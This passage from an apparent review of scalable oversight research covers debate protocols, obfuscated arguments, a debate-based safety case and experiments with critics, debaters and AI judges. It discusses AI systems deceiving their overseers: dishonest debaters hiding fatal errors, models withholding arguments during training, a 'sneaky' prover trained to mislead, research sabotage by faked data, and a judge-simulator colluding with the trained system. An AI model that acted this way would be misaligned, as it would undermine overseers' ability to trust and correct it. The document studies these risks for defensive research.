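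The task is a set of instructions that takes *T* steps, some of which consult *O*. In training, the debaters predict what people would say, and only the judge asks real people. The number of times the judge consults *O* therefore measures the human work each debate needs.

In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out all *T* steps, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge can also question separate copies of the debaters, which makes it harder for them to keep a lie consistent. If *O* always answers the same question the same way, the number of queries stays constant however large *T* is. For example, a debate about a 40,000-page report could require no more human judgements than one about a 400-page report.

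A second protocol allows *O*'s answers to vary randomly, as answers from different people might. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out any with clear methodological flaws. She predicts that three-quarters of people would see such a flaw in one study. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

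The number of queries now grows with *K*², where *K* measures how sensitive the final answer is to individual judgements. If every probability in *O* shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K*δ. When a report's conclusion depends on 400 separate judgements all being right, *K* can be about 400, which makes *K*² 160,000, and it would be simpler to ask all 400 questions. The protocol saves work only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*.

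A constant number of queries can also be very large. Even with *K* = 1, the protocol as printed requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, though constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary.

Two competing debaters are useful when a computation can consult a black box, because some of the main theorems about checking a single, untrusted prover are false in that setting. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies single-prover protocols for such computations, so competition may not always be necessary.

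Both 2023 protocols assume that a person with enough time could check the whole argument, and that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. Both protocols also take *O* as the standard of correctness. The second allows for variation between raters, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when *O* is wrong on some of the questions.

### Why honesty can win without being the only way to win

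These theorems show that an honest strategy can win, but not that only honest strategies win. In the protocol with a random oracle, an honest debater with the right answer wins at least 60% of the time against any opponent. A debater with a wrong answer wins at most 40% of the time against an opponent who plays the honest strategy, but could win more often against other opponents. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can widen the gap between the 60% and 40% bounds.

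Training may pair a debater with a much worse opponent. Suppose Bob misses most of the flaws in Alice's arguments, so she wins 70% of debates when she argues honestly and 90% when she argues dishonestly. Training will then make her more dishonest, even though Bob could beat her if he played well. If Bob learns to find the flaws, her dishonest arguments will start to lose, and the problem may correct itself.

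Showing that only honesty wins requires a result about *equilibria*, the states in which neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. The debaters would have to give correct answers in every equilibrium, and training would have to reach one. Even this wouldn't show that the debaters argue honestly, because a debater can defend a correct answer with misleading arguments.

An honest debater may also lose because winning would take more computing power than anyone has.

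### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that in tests of debate with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They had no remedy for these *obfuscated arguments* and thought the problem might limit amplification as well as debate.

In the standard example, Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Bob can quickly show that it isn't prime by running the Miller–Rabin test, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice splits the numbers from 2 to its square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false but not which one.

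Bob picks a range, Alice splits it into ten again, and after about 300 rounds they reach a single number. Bob's chance of guessing correctly every time is about 1 in 10^300. So in almost every debate the last number isn't a factor, and Alice wins even though both know she is wrong.

A judge could run the Miller–Rabin test too, but most questions have no such test. The judge also can't rule against Alice whenever Bob distrusts her argument but can't say why. If the number really were prime, an honest Alice could make the same argument, and Bob would find no flaw because there would be none. In the report review, Bob may have good general reasons to think the model is unsafe but be unable to say which of the 400 pages is wrong.

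Doubly-efficient debate avoids the obfuscated arguments problem by making Alice write out the complete argument in a form that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this version can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when a version that an AI system could judge is short. The debaters then have to break the question into parts as they go, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

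### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by giving Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is, not find a false one. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, then breaks that subclaim into smaller ones. In the last round, human judgement settles the matter.

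Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she correctly says whether his probability was too high or too low. In the last round, the error is the gap between his probability and the human verdict. In earlier rounds, it is the gap between his probability for a claim and the probability implied by his new probabilities for the claim's parts.

Suppose one of the report's 20 chapters is wrong and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each chapter a 95% chance of being right. Alice picks one and says that 95% is too low. If a person judged that chapter straight away, she would gain 0.05 in 19 cases out of 20 and lose 0.95 in the other, so her average gain would be zero. She can expect to gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the mistake is. Bob can also say that the report is almost certainly wrong, because he is sure that one chapter is. Alice then loses most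 of an opening reward that depends on how well his estimate agrees with her claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that holds down her reward in this way with a limited amount of extra computing. Their bound on the extra computing includes the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 if Alice splits claims in two, but about 10^18 if she splits the report into 20 chapters. The method is therefore practical only when each split has few parts.

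It also requires *stability*, meaning small changes in the subclaims' probabilities must not greatly change the verdict on the main claim. More exactly, a step is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

The paper's example is a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. To reverse the majority, someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies. If they choose that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being overturned and the majority is certain to be reversed, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

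By contrast, when a conclusion requires all *q* subclaims to be true, a different one could be wrong each time, so ρ equals *q*. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the argument. Halving a 400-page report until a single page is left takes nine rounds. If both halves must be right each time, ρ is 2 and the guaranteed reward is 1/1,024. Training would then need about 500 debates to get a useful signal, which is no better than checking every page.

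The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim that could come up. A system that recognises bad research plans from experience but can't break that judgement into parts it can defend doesn't meet this condition.

If these conditions hold for nearly all questions, Alice answers almost all of them correctly in every equilibrium where she commits to a strategy first and Bob responds. This comes much closer to showing that a debater can win only by being honest. But the result holds on average, so the judge may still pick the wrong side in a particular debate. The theorem's definition of stability has also changed. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error that three of its authors found in the main theorem of an earlier version.

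When Alice has only unstable arguments, Bob can assign low probabilities and she tends to lose even if she is right. This makes the method less useful but doesn't reward false answers. Mathematical proofs are likely to be unstable because one false step can ruin them, while empirical conclusions often rest on many pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and keep prover-estimator debate for fuzzier ones. Some fuzzy tasks may therefore suit this kind of debate better than crisp ones do, if people judge the individual pieces reliably.

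### What a safety case based on debate would need

A *safety case* is a developer's argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show about a system trained by debate. They imagine a system that does AI research in a datacentre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger considered in the paper is that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

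The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The last claim restricts the argument to low-stakes settings, where serious harm requires many bad actions. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be. If the system takes 1,000 actions and ε is 1%, about ten of them may be bad, so the developer must show that sabotage would require clearly more than ten.

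The first claim requires what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees. A model might avoid trying certain strong arguments in training so that training never reinforces them. A debater could hide a good counterargument from people this way, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out robustly.

The second claim requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. The sketch uses prover-estimator debate for this, so it also depends on stability. But that protocol doesn't check whether Alice uses words consistently. She could define "safe" differently in chapters 3 and 15, and each chapter might pass even though the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Debating whether a paper contains untrue claims may also miss statements that are true but misleading, which is again the problem of subtle omissions.

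*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for moving away from established practice in safety-critical industries, where a safety case guides work on hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch covers training and use, but it describes only one of its three threats, research sabotage, in detail.

The second claim also depends on good human input. Buhl and colleagues use ε for the error rate of the trained system, so it doesn't set how much error a judge may make. They expect a judge's random errors to average out over training, but they require a limit on systematic errors, both in the people and in the model that simulates their judgements. Their sketch doesn't specify how low this limit must be.

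Better debating can't remove these systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues measure debate against an imaginary process that follows every possible line of argument and has simulated human judges rule on each one. Debate is supposed to reach the same answers with much less work. If the judges consistently misread one kind of evidence, the imaginary process makes the same mistake, and so does a perfect debate. For example, if this misreading leads to the wrong answer on 3% of questions, a developer who needs ε below 1% has to improve the judges or keep those questions away from them.

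Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block claims that people are likely to misjudge. They also suggest testing judges in trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where the correct answers are known, but warn that the results might not apply to other subjects. They exclude questions that involve value judgements, but still expect cognitive biases and faulty reasoning. They consider good human input among the hardest parts of the whole case.

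## Experiments with critics, debates and AI judges

If AI assistance extends human judgement, people who have it should judge more accurately than people who don't. Researchers can measure this only if they know which judgements are right, and nobody knows that for the tasks where people most need assistance. They therefore experiment on other tasks, whose answers they know but withhold from the judge.

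### Ways to score a judge

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, which uses experts to test an oversight method. Researchers pick a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts, then ask the ordinary people to get reliable work out of the model without expert help. Her example, given in Anthropic's 2022 study, is medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor has read, along with many outdated and false claims. People without medical training question or retrain the model until they trust its advice, and doctors check the advice only after that.

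Sandwiching can't show whether a method still works when no experts are left to check it. It also counts any mistake the experts share as correct.

Most studies replace the experts with an answer key that the judge can't see. This is much cheaper, but it restricts the studies to questions that can have a key, usually with two or four options. Someone reviewing a safety report has no list of possible answers to choose from. If ordinary people could do the task unaided, researchers also have to handicap them, for instance by hiding a text or setting a time limit.

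Researchers can also plant a known mistake in a sound piece of work and record whether a reviewer finds it. They can do this even when nobody could write an answer key for the whole task, but the results are weak evidence of whether reviewers would catch mistakes that nobody knew how to plant, such as one that everyone in a field makes. Reviewers must also see some sound work, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything would get a perfect score.

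### People questioning an unreliable assistant

Anthropic ran a simplified sandwiching experiment with a 52-billion-parameter chat model, using an answer key instead of experts. One group of participants answered exam questions from MMLU. Another group had five minutes per question to answer reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY, about stories of around 5,000 words that normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it.

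| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simplest prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone at its best. They learned to ask for quotations and look them up in the story, to ask about each option in a fresh conversation, and to distrust the model's arithmetic.

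The participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which real supervisors wouldn't. Each group began with five people, and Anthropic dropped one from each for doing too well alone (84% and 89%). The experiment was designed for people who know less than the model. The remaining participants were often overconfident. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, their combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, and 19% of those answers were wrong.

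Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed these data in *Confirmation bias* and found that participants were less likely to get an MMLU question right if they had more than one exchange with the model. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. But the pattern also fits a strategy in which participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest, without ever evaluating the model.

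A rough calculation suggests that this strategy alone could explain the participants' score. The questions had four options, so people who scored 57.2% alone could have known about 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they kept those 43% and copied the model on everything else, and the model was right on 57.2% of those questions, as it was overall, they would have scored 75.6%. They actually scored 75.4%. The model was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard, so the participants may have done some real evaluation too. The gain from copying depends on people knowing answers that the model gets wrong, and Recchia and colleagues expect that advantage to shrink as models improve.

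They then ran two studies of their own, in which participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 participants answered difficult two-option questions. The model, a version of GPT-4, got 75% of these right. All participants could talk with the model, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. Reading both sides gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on questions where the model was wrong.

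In the second study, participants read long answers by GPT-4 and checked them through online research. One group also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. Giving a judge time and sources may strengthen a mistaken belief, perhaps because people look for evidence that supports what they have just read.

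Other research on people working with AI also gives reasons for caution. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and this was typical when the AI was better. The review found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

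### Training critics and provers

Developers can train a model to point out flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF at OpenAI to train models that write comments on problems in code. When the code contained errors that a language model had made by itself, people preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

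The researchers also ran the critics on ChatGPT training data that earlier raters had called flawless. The critics found hundreds of errors, even though they had trained on code and most of these tasks didn't involve it. The original raters presumably missed those errors because nobody pointed them out. This supports the idea that people often miss mistakes they could recognise.

The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer false ones. Running the program will often show that a reported bug isn't real. If a critic says that a safety report relies too heavily on one experiment, the reviewer has no such test and must judge the objection, and a false objection may sound as convincing as a valid one. People's preference for a comment is also weaker evidence than a confirmed bug, since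 they may prefer comments that are thorough but wrong.

*Prover-verifier* training tries to make the original work easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained three kinds of model in repeated rounds:

1. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
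3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts, which gives the next verifier harder examples to learn from.

Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although the provers were trained to satisfy a small model, not people. But people got worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same procedure also produced a model better at misleading them.

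The procedure needs correct labels throughout, both to train the verifier to predict correctness and to tell the helpful prover's successes from the sneaky one's. The results show that training on tasks with an oracle can make a model's answers easier to check for people who don't have the oracle. They leave open whether the model would also write checkable answers on tasks where no oracle exists.

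### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Early experiments on debate mostly hid a text from the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science-fiction stories from QuALITY. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could read the story. Each defended one of two answers, one right and one wrong, and could show the judge short quotations that the software confirmed were genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

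The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to a single expert who must defend the wrong answer half the time. This imitates the worst case of RLHF, where people can't tell true answers from false ones that sound true.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a difference that just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). Dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. The debates were also shorter, and judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average in them, so they weren't succeeding by reading most of it themselves.

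When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate gave no advantage over consultancy, with judges 78% accurate in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 rarely quoted useful new evidence and was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were more accurate when the GPT-4 consultant was dishonest (87%) than when it was honest (74%).

The mistakes in human debates suggest some room for improvement. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater left out important evidence, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before anyone could reply to a lie. Better honest debaters would leave out important evidence less often, but dishonest debaters would improve too.

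In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Each debater wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model chose the most persuasive. Without help, human judges got 60% of the questions right and a language-model judge got 48%, about the same as guessing. Accuracy rose to 78% for people and 54% for the model with a single consultant, and to 88% and 76% with debate.

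The researchers also varied how persuasive the models were, measured by how often a judge sided with them, which doesn't require the answer key. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. This is some of the best evidence that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, which is the hope behind debate. It also fits the theorems on debate, although those assume perfect play and these debaters fell far short of it.

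The result depends on the quotations. A program compared each one with the story and marked it as verified if the words matched, and the judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations. This program is an oracle for a small but important part of the task. Khan and colleagues say that without it a dishonest debater could make up a different story, and a judge who hadn't read the real one couldn't tell.

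They also acknowledge that their debaters differed from their judges only in having the text. The language-model judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story, compared with 76% through debate. It could already answer these questions given the right passages, and debate supplied them. A person supervising a more capable system may have the whole report and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

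### When the judge has the same information

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate also helps when the judge is less able than the debaters. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three, as before, only the debaters could read the text. Five gave the judge and the debaters the same information and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and common misconceptions. The last task combined images and text. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were four language models, three of them weaker than the debaters.

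Debate did better than consultancy on all three kinds of task. But consultancy is a weak baseline, because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores only 50%. The same judge answering the question alone is a stronger baseline.

When the text was hidden, debate did better than the unaided judge, except with the weakest judge. Letting the judge read the text did better still, even for weak judges. When the judge already had all the information, the advantage mostly disappeared:

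| Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same as the debaters | Worse |

The experiments in the two middle rows most resemble a person supervising a more capable system, because the judges were weaker than the debaters but could still follow them. Together, the results suggest that debate helps a little or not at all. More rounds of debate didn't help, and neither did choosing the most persuasive of four arguments. On these tasks, stronger debaters made little difference to the judge's accuracy.

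Kenton and colleagues remain optimistic, mainly because they prompted the models to debate but didn't train them to. Models trained to win debates might attack each other's claims more effectively. Judges might also improve with practice, since developers usually train models to answer questions, not to judge arguments. The models tested are well behind current ones, so the effects may differ in size today.

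In a more realistic part of the study, the AI system chose which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 84% of the questions where everyone had the same information. A judge who talked only to this system tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. When a second debater opposed it, the judge caught many more of its wrong answers but also rejected some right ones. Similarly, Recchia and colleagues found that reading arguments for both sides made people more accurate where the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

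An example with invented rates shows why this trade can still be worthwhile. Suppose the system is right on 84% of questions. After hearing only the system, a judge accepts 95% of its right answers and rejects 20% of its wrong ones. After a debate, the judge accepts 88% of the right answers and rejects 50% of the wrong ones. The judge's overall accuracy falls slightly, from 83% to 82%, but the share of questions on which it approves a wrong answer falls from 12.8% to 8%. Training can multiply wrong answers that win approval, so judging after a debate may produce a better model despite the slightly lower accuracy.

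### Critiques of critiques

If critiques help people judge answers, critiques of critiques might help them judge critiques. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this first with people at every level. Two people answer a multiple-choice question. Another person reads both answers, writes a critique and gives an answer. Someone at the next level reads two such critiques and the original answers, then also gives an answer. The 32 participants were graduates, and each of the five tasks had 64 questions.

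Each level takes more work because it uses everything from the levels below it. By the researchers' count, one critique of critiques takes about as much effort as five plain answers, so they compared it with majority votes among answers and among first-level critiques at about the same total effort.

| Task | One answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
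| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil-service reasoning | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

A critique of critiques was 12 to 24 percentage points more accurate than a single answer. A vote among plain answers achieved more than half of that gain on every task, so much of it came from having several opinions. The second level added between 0 and 4 points over a vote among first-level critiques, and with 64 questions per task, 4 points is fewer than three questions. A third level, tested on two of the tasks, added a similar amount. The researchers also report that people became more confident at higher levels, but people in the Recchia experiments became more confident in wrong answers too.

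The same people then judged work by Qwen models on questions that were too hard for most of them. On school mathematics, they got 43.8% right on their own, while the larger model got 63.3%. People reading its answers got 68.8%, those reading its critiques of those answers got 70.3%, and those reading its critiques of critiques got 65.6%. People also did worse with critiques of critiques than with critiques in two of the other three combinations of task and model.

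People improved on the model's answers, even though the model was better at the task than they were. But before the experiment, the researchers removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, because identical answers leave nothing to compare. This also removed the model's most systematic errors, the ones a supervisor most needs help with.

Wen and colleagues also had models criticise their own answers without people involved, and this mostly failed. Given one right and one wrong answer, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the right one 55.5% of the time and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model 42.3% of the time. When both answers were wrong, Qwen reached the right answer in only 1.1% of cases and Gemma in 13.6%. By the third level of criticism, these figures were 1.3% and 2.7%. Both models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may be better at rejecting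 two wrong answers, but extra levels didn't make up for this weakness.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can reject a flawed proof for a bad reason, perhaps because it looks too short, and still be marked correct against an answer key. The same judge may then accept a longer flawed proof. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) introduces five datasets that record what is wrong with each flawed solution, in addition to labeling it as flawed.

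The datasets cover medicine, science, mathematics and programming, and one also includes law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Some flaws are mistakes that models made on questions chosen to be hard for them. Experts or models introduced the others deliberately, and people reviewed the models' attempts. With both kinds, researchers can test whether a method that finds planted mistakes also finds natural ones.

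Each judge gets one score for saying whether the solution is flawed and another for finding the error that the expert found. One part of the programming dataset isolates the difference by using arguments that give the right verdict on a program but don't correctly explain what is wrong with it. The judge has to notice that the explanation is mistaken.

In debate and critique, a dishonest argument can lead to a correct verdict. If judges become less accurate on harder questions, they may find the debates difficult, or debaters may have started to win with bad arguments. Researchers can't tell which from an answer key, but with a record of the actual flaws they can check whether debaters are pointing to real ones.

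A record of flaws is still a kind of answer key, and experts had to write it. A Claude model decides whether the error a judge describes matches the expert's, so the score also depends on how that model compares the two. A judge who finds a real flaw that the experts overlooked would lose a point.

### The missing fuzzy tasks

These experiments don't show a divide between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Debate did little to help judges on the tasks that included mathematics, which is about as crisp as tasks get. The largest gains from debate came on questions about stories, which sometimes require interpretation. Debate helped most when the judge lacked a text, which the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks can't explain. In the critique experiment with people, second-level critiques helped slightly more on mathematics than on Chinese reading, but the difference was two or three questions.

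The experiments provide so little evidence about fuzzy tasks partly because researchers removed the fuzzy questions. Khan and colleagues used only questions that all readers with enough time had agreed on and rated unambiguous. *FindTheFlaws* leaves out sentences from its law and surgery solutions unless most of the experts agreed on whether they were correct. These choices are sensible for scoring, since a disputed answer key would mark some good judgements as wrong, but they exclude the cases where reasonable experts disagree.

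The debaters in the Michael study still found some ambiguity, rating about 10% of the supposedly clear questions as a toss-up. Judges could get these right by working out what the question's author probably had in mind. Michael and colleagues point out that this wouldn't be possible if a real user asked an ambiguous question, because the best answer would depend on the user's situation and values. The debaters would have to find these out, and could also try to persuade the user to adopt a misleading version of the question. The study's judges also started with almost no opinion about the stories, whereas people often have strong views about political or ethical questions.

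One observation hints that assistance is less useful on fuzzier questions. Participants in Anthropic's experiment noticed that the model was more likely to make things up when a question was open to interpretation, such as what a story's message was. This impression comes from their notes, and nobody measured the effect.

Researchers can also test a judge without an answer key by checking whether it agrees with itself. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) did this with six models that judge whether an AI system's reply breaks a rule. They used 57 rules based on the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, and note that the spec has no ground truth. The models assessed 500 conversations, judging each rule alone and also all the rules together.

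Liao and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The AI system replies that it is generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without recommending a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this reply broke the rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violations when given the full set of rules.

This was typical. When a rule appeared with the others, verdicts changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, and almost always became more lenient. Many of the largest changes were on rules about style, such as being warm or concise. But the judges also became more lenient about some of the most important rules, including one on staying within an agreed scope of action.

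The researchers also measured how often the verdict on a set of rules contradicted the verdicts on each rule separately, counting the set as broken if any rule was broken. This happened in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. The rise doesn't show that judges become more lenient towards each rule as the set grows, because false reports of violations on individual rules could also cause it. If a judge wrongly reported a violation 1% of the time for each rule alone, and these errors were independent, at least one false report would occur in 2% of conversations with two rules and 44% with 57.

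It also doesn't show which verdict is right. A judge that sees only one rule may be too strict, and courts often interpret a provision in light of the surrounding text. The melatonin reply looks like a real violation that the judge missed, but a judge that finds a reply not warm enough may be right to change its verdict when it sees that another rule calls for brevity.

Making the judges go through the rules one by one made three of the six models more consistent and two less consistent. Liao and colleagues got better results by revising the rules, and by training a judge so that its verdicts on the whole set matched its verdicts on single rules. They say it would be equally valid to train the judge's verdicts on single rules to match its verdicts on the whole set, so a developer has to decide which reading of the rules the judge should learn.

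## Whether recursive evaluation removes the oracle or moves it

In *recursive evaluation*, AI systems help people judge an output, and other AI systems help people judge that help. The result still rests on a base judgement, but adding levels can affect the need for an oracle in three ways:

- It *removes* the need if the final verdicts stay right even when the base judgement is systematically wrong.
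- It *reduces* the need if the verdicts still depend on good base judgements, but people have to make fewer of them, or easier ones.
- It *moves* the need if a judgement as hard as the original turns up somewhere else in the process.

One method can do two of these at once, for instance by saving people most of the work but moving one hard decision to a different step.

We can test whether a method removes the oracle or moves it by giving the supervisor a specific false belief and following its effects. Suppose the supervisor with the 400-page safety report wrongly believes that if a model behaves well in English, it will behave well in any language. The tests in Chapter 12 are only in English.

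### Three methods and one false belief

In a debate, Bob objects that chapter 12 covers only English. Alice replies that the language makes no difference, and the supervisor wrongly agrees. Bob can still win by attacking another flaw that the supervisor judges correctly. He may also change the supervisor's mind, perhaps by pointing to a transcript on page 310 in which the model gave dangerous advice in Swahili. The supervisor can recognise dangerous advice once someone translates it, so the debate has reduced the need for an oracle by replacing a judgement she gets wrong with one she gets right. If there is no such transcript and no other serious flaw, the supervisor's false belief about language will probably decide the debate.

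Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a rule that would let debate tolerate some of these mistakes. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose any set of questions up to that share and replace the human answers with his own. If debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives errors on a share ε of questions. Bob could override the supervisor's verdict on languages, so her false belief would no longer protect the report. The rule removes the need for a correct base judgement as long as the share of errors stays within ε.

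Bob can also override correct answers, which may prevent Alice from proving many true claims. A commenter on the post imagines a judge who can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny share of all the judge's answers, so Bob could override all of them. Alice could then prove only what she could have proved without the judge.

The share ε also depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer them towards unusual questions that mostly fall within that 1%. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still be assuming that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

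Wei Dai asked in the same discussion how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no ground truth. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give better answers to compare with. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the method stops making progress, then lower it a little. He admitted this wasn't a great option, since it sets ε by whether the method still makes progress rather than by how often people are wrong. The rule therefore moves part of the problem into choosing ε.

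Recursive reward modelling saves the supervisor work, but her false belief now affects which objections she sees, because the agent that criticises the report learns from her ratings of its objections. If she rates every objection about languages as unimportant, the agent learns to stop raising them, and a better-informed colleague who later relies on its comments won't hear of the problem either.

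A supervisor can write twelve criteria and have an AI judge apply them to thousands of reports. If she leaves out a criterion about which languages the model was tested in, no report loses points for ignoring languages. An expert could instead write a criterion that requires tests in every language people will use with the model, and the judge could apply it correctly whatever the supervisor believes. The hard judgement has then moved to the expert, which is a gain because the expert makes it only once. But if the criterion asks for "enough" languages, the judge has to decide how many are enough.

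A rubric can also leave out standards that people apply without writing them down. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several AI judges with human ratings on seven benchmarks that used ordered scales. On all seven, the AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. On six, all the language-model judges gave lower scores on average than people did. The human raters had followed each benchmark's own instructions, while the AI judges used rubrics prepared by the researchers. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unstated conventions among the raters could explain the lower scores.

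The human ratings are not always a good standard either. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges agreed with the ratings of language learners' essays at only 0.18, while individual raters agreed with their colleagues at 0.50. The raters seem to have shared a standard that the judges did not apply. On whole dialogues, raters agreed with their colleagues at only 0.29 and the judges agreed with the ratings at 0.35, so those ratings may be too noisy to show who was wrong.

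### Simulated judges, combined answers and the choice of protocol

The debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute relies on a model that simulates human judges. Their main worry is that this model could deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained. They hope to rule this out by testing whether the simulator is capable of such deception, but this is feasible only if the simulator can do its job without being very capable. Developers then have to judge whether the tests are good enough.

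Someone must also decide how to combine the answers. Suppose ten findings each support the conclusion that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, all ten are misleading about once in ten million cases. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the risk is at least 5%. A supervisor could judge each finding perfectly and still be far too confident in the conclusion by treating the findings as independent.

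Bowkis and colleagues say that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine such answers. They add that comparing findings in pairs isn't enough, because groups of findings can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. Judging how the findings are related may be as hard as judging the whole report, in which case dividing up the report only moves the difficulty.

Choosing a protocol takes judgement as well. The designers of a debate decide whether to allow counterarguments, when to consult a person and how to train the judges. UK AISI's case depends on the assumption that following every line of argument, if that were possible, would give correct answers. Nobody can test this directly, and it could fail where people know something only from having seen many examples and can't put it into an argument. A developer who chooses debate accepts that such knowledge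 matters little for the questions at hand.

### A simple model of repeated evaluation

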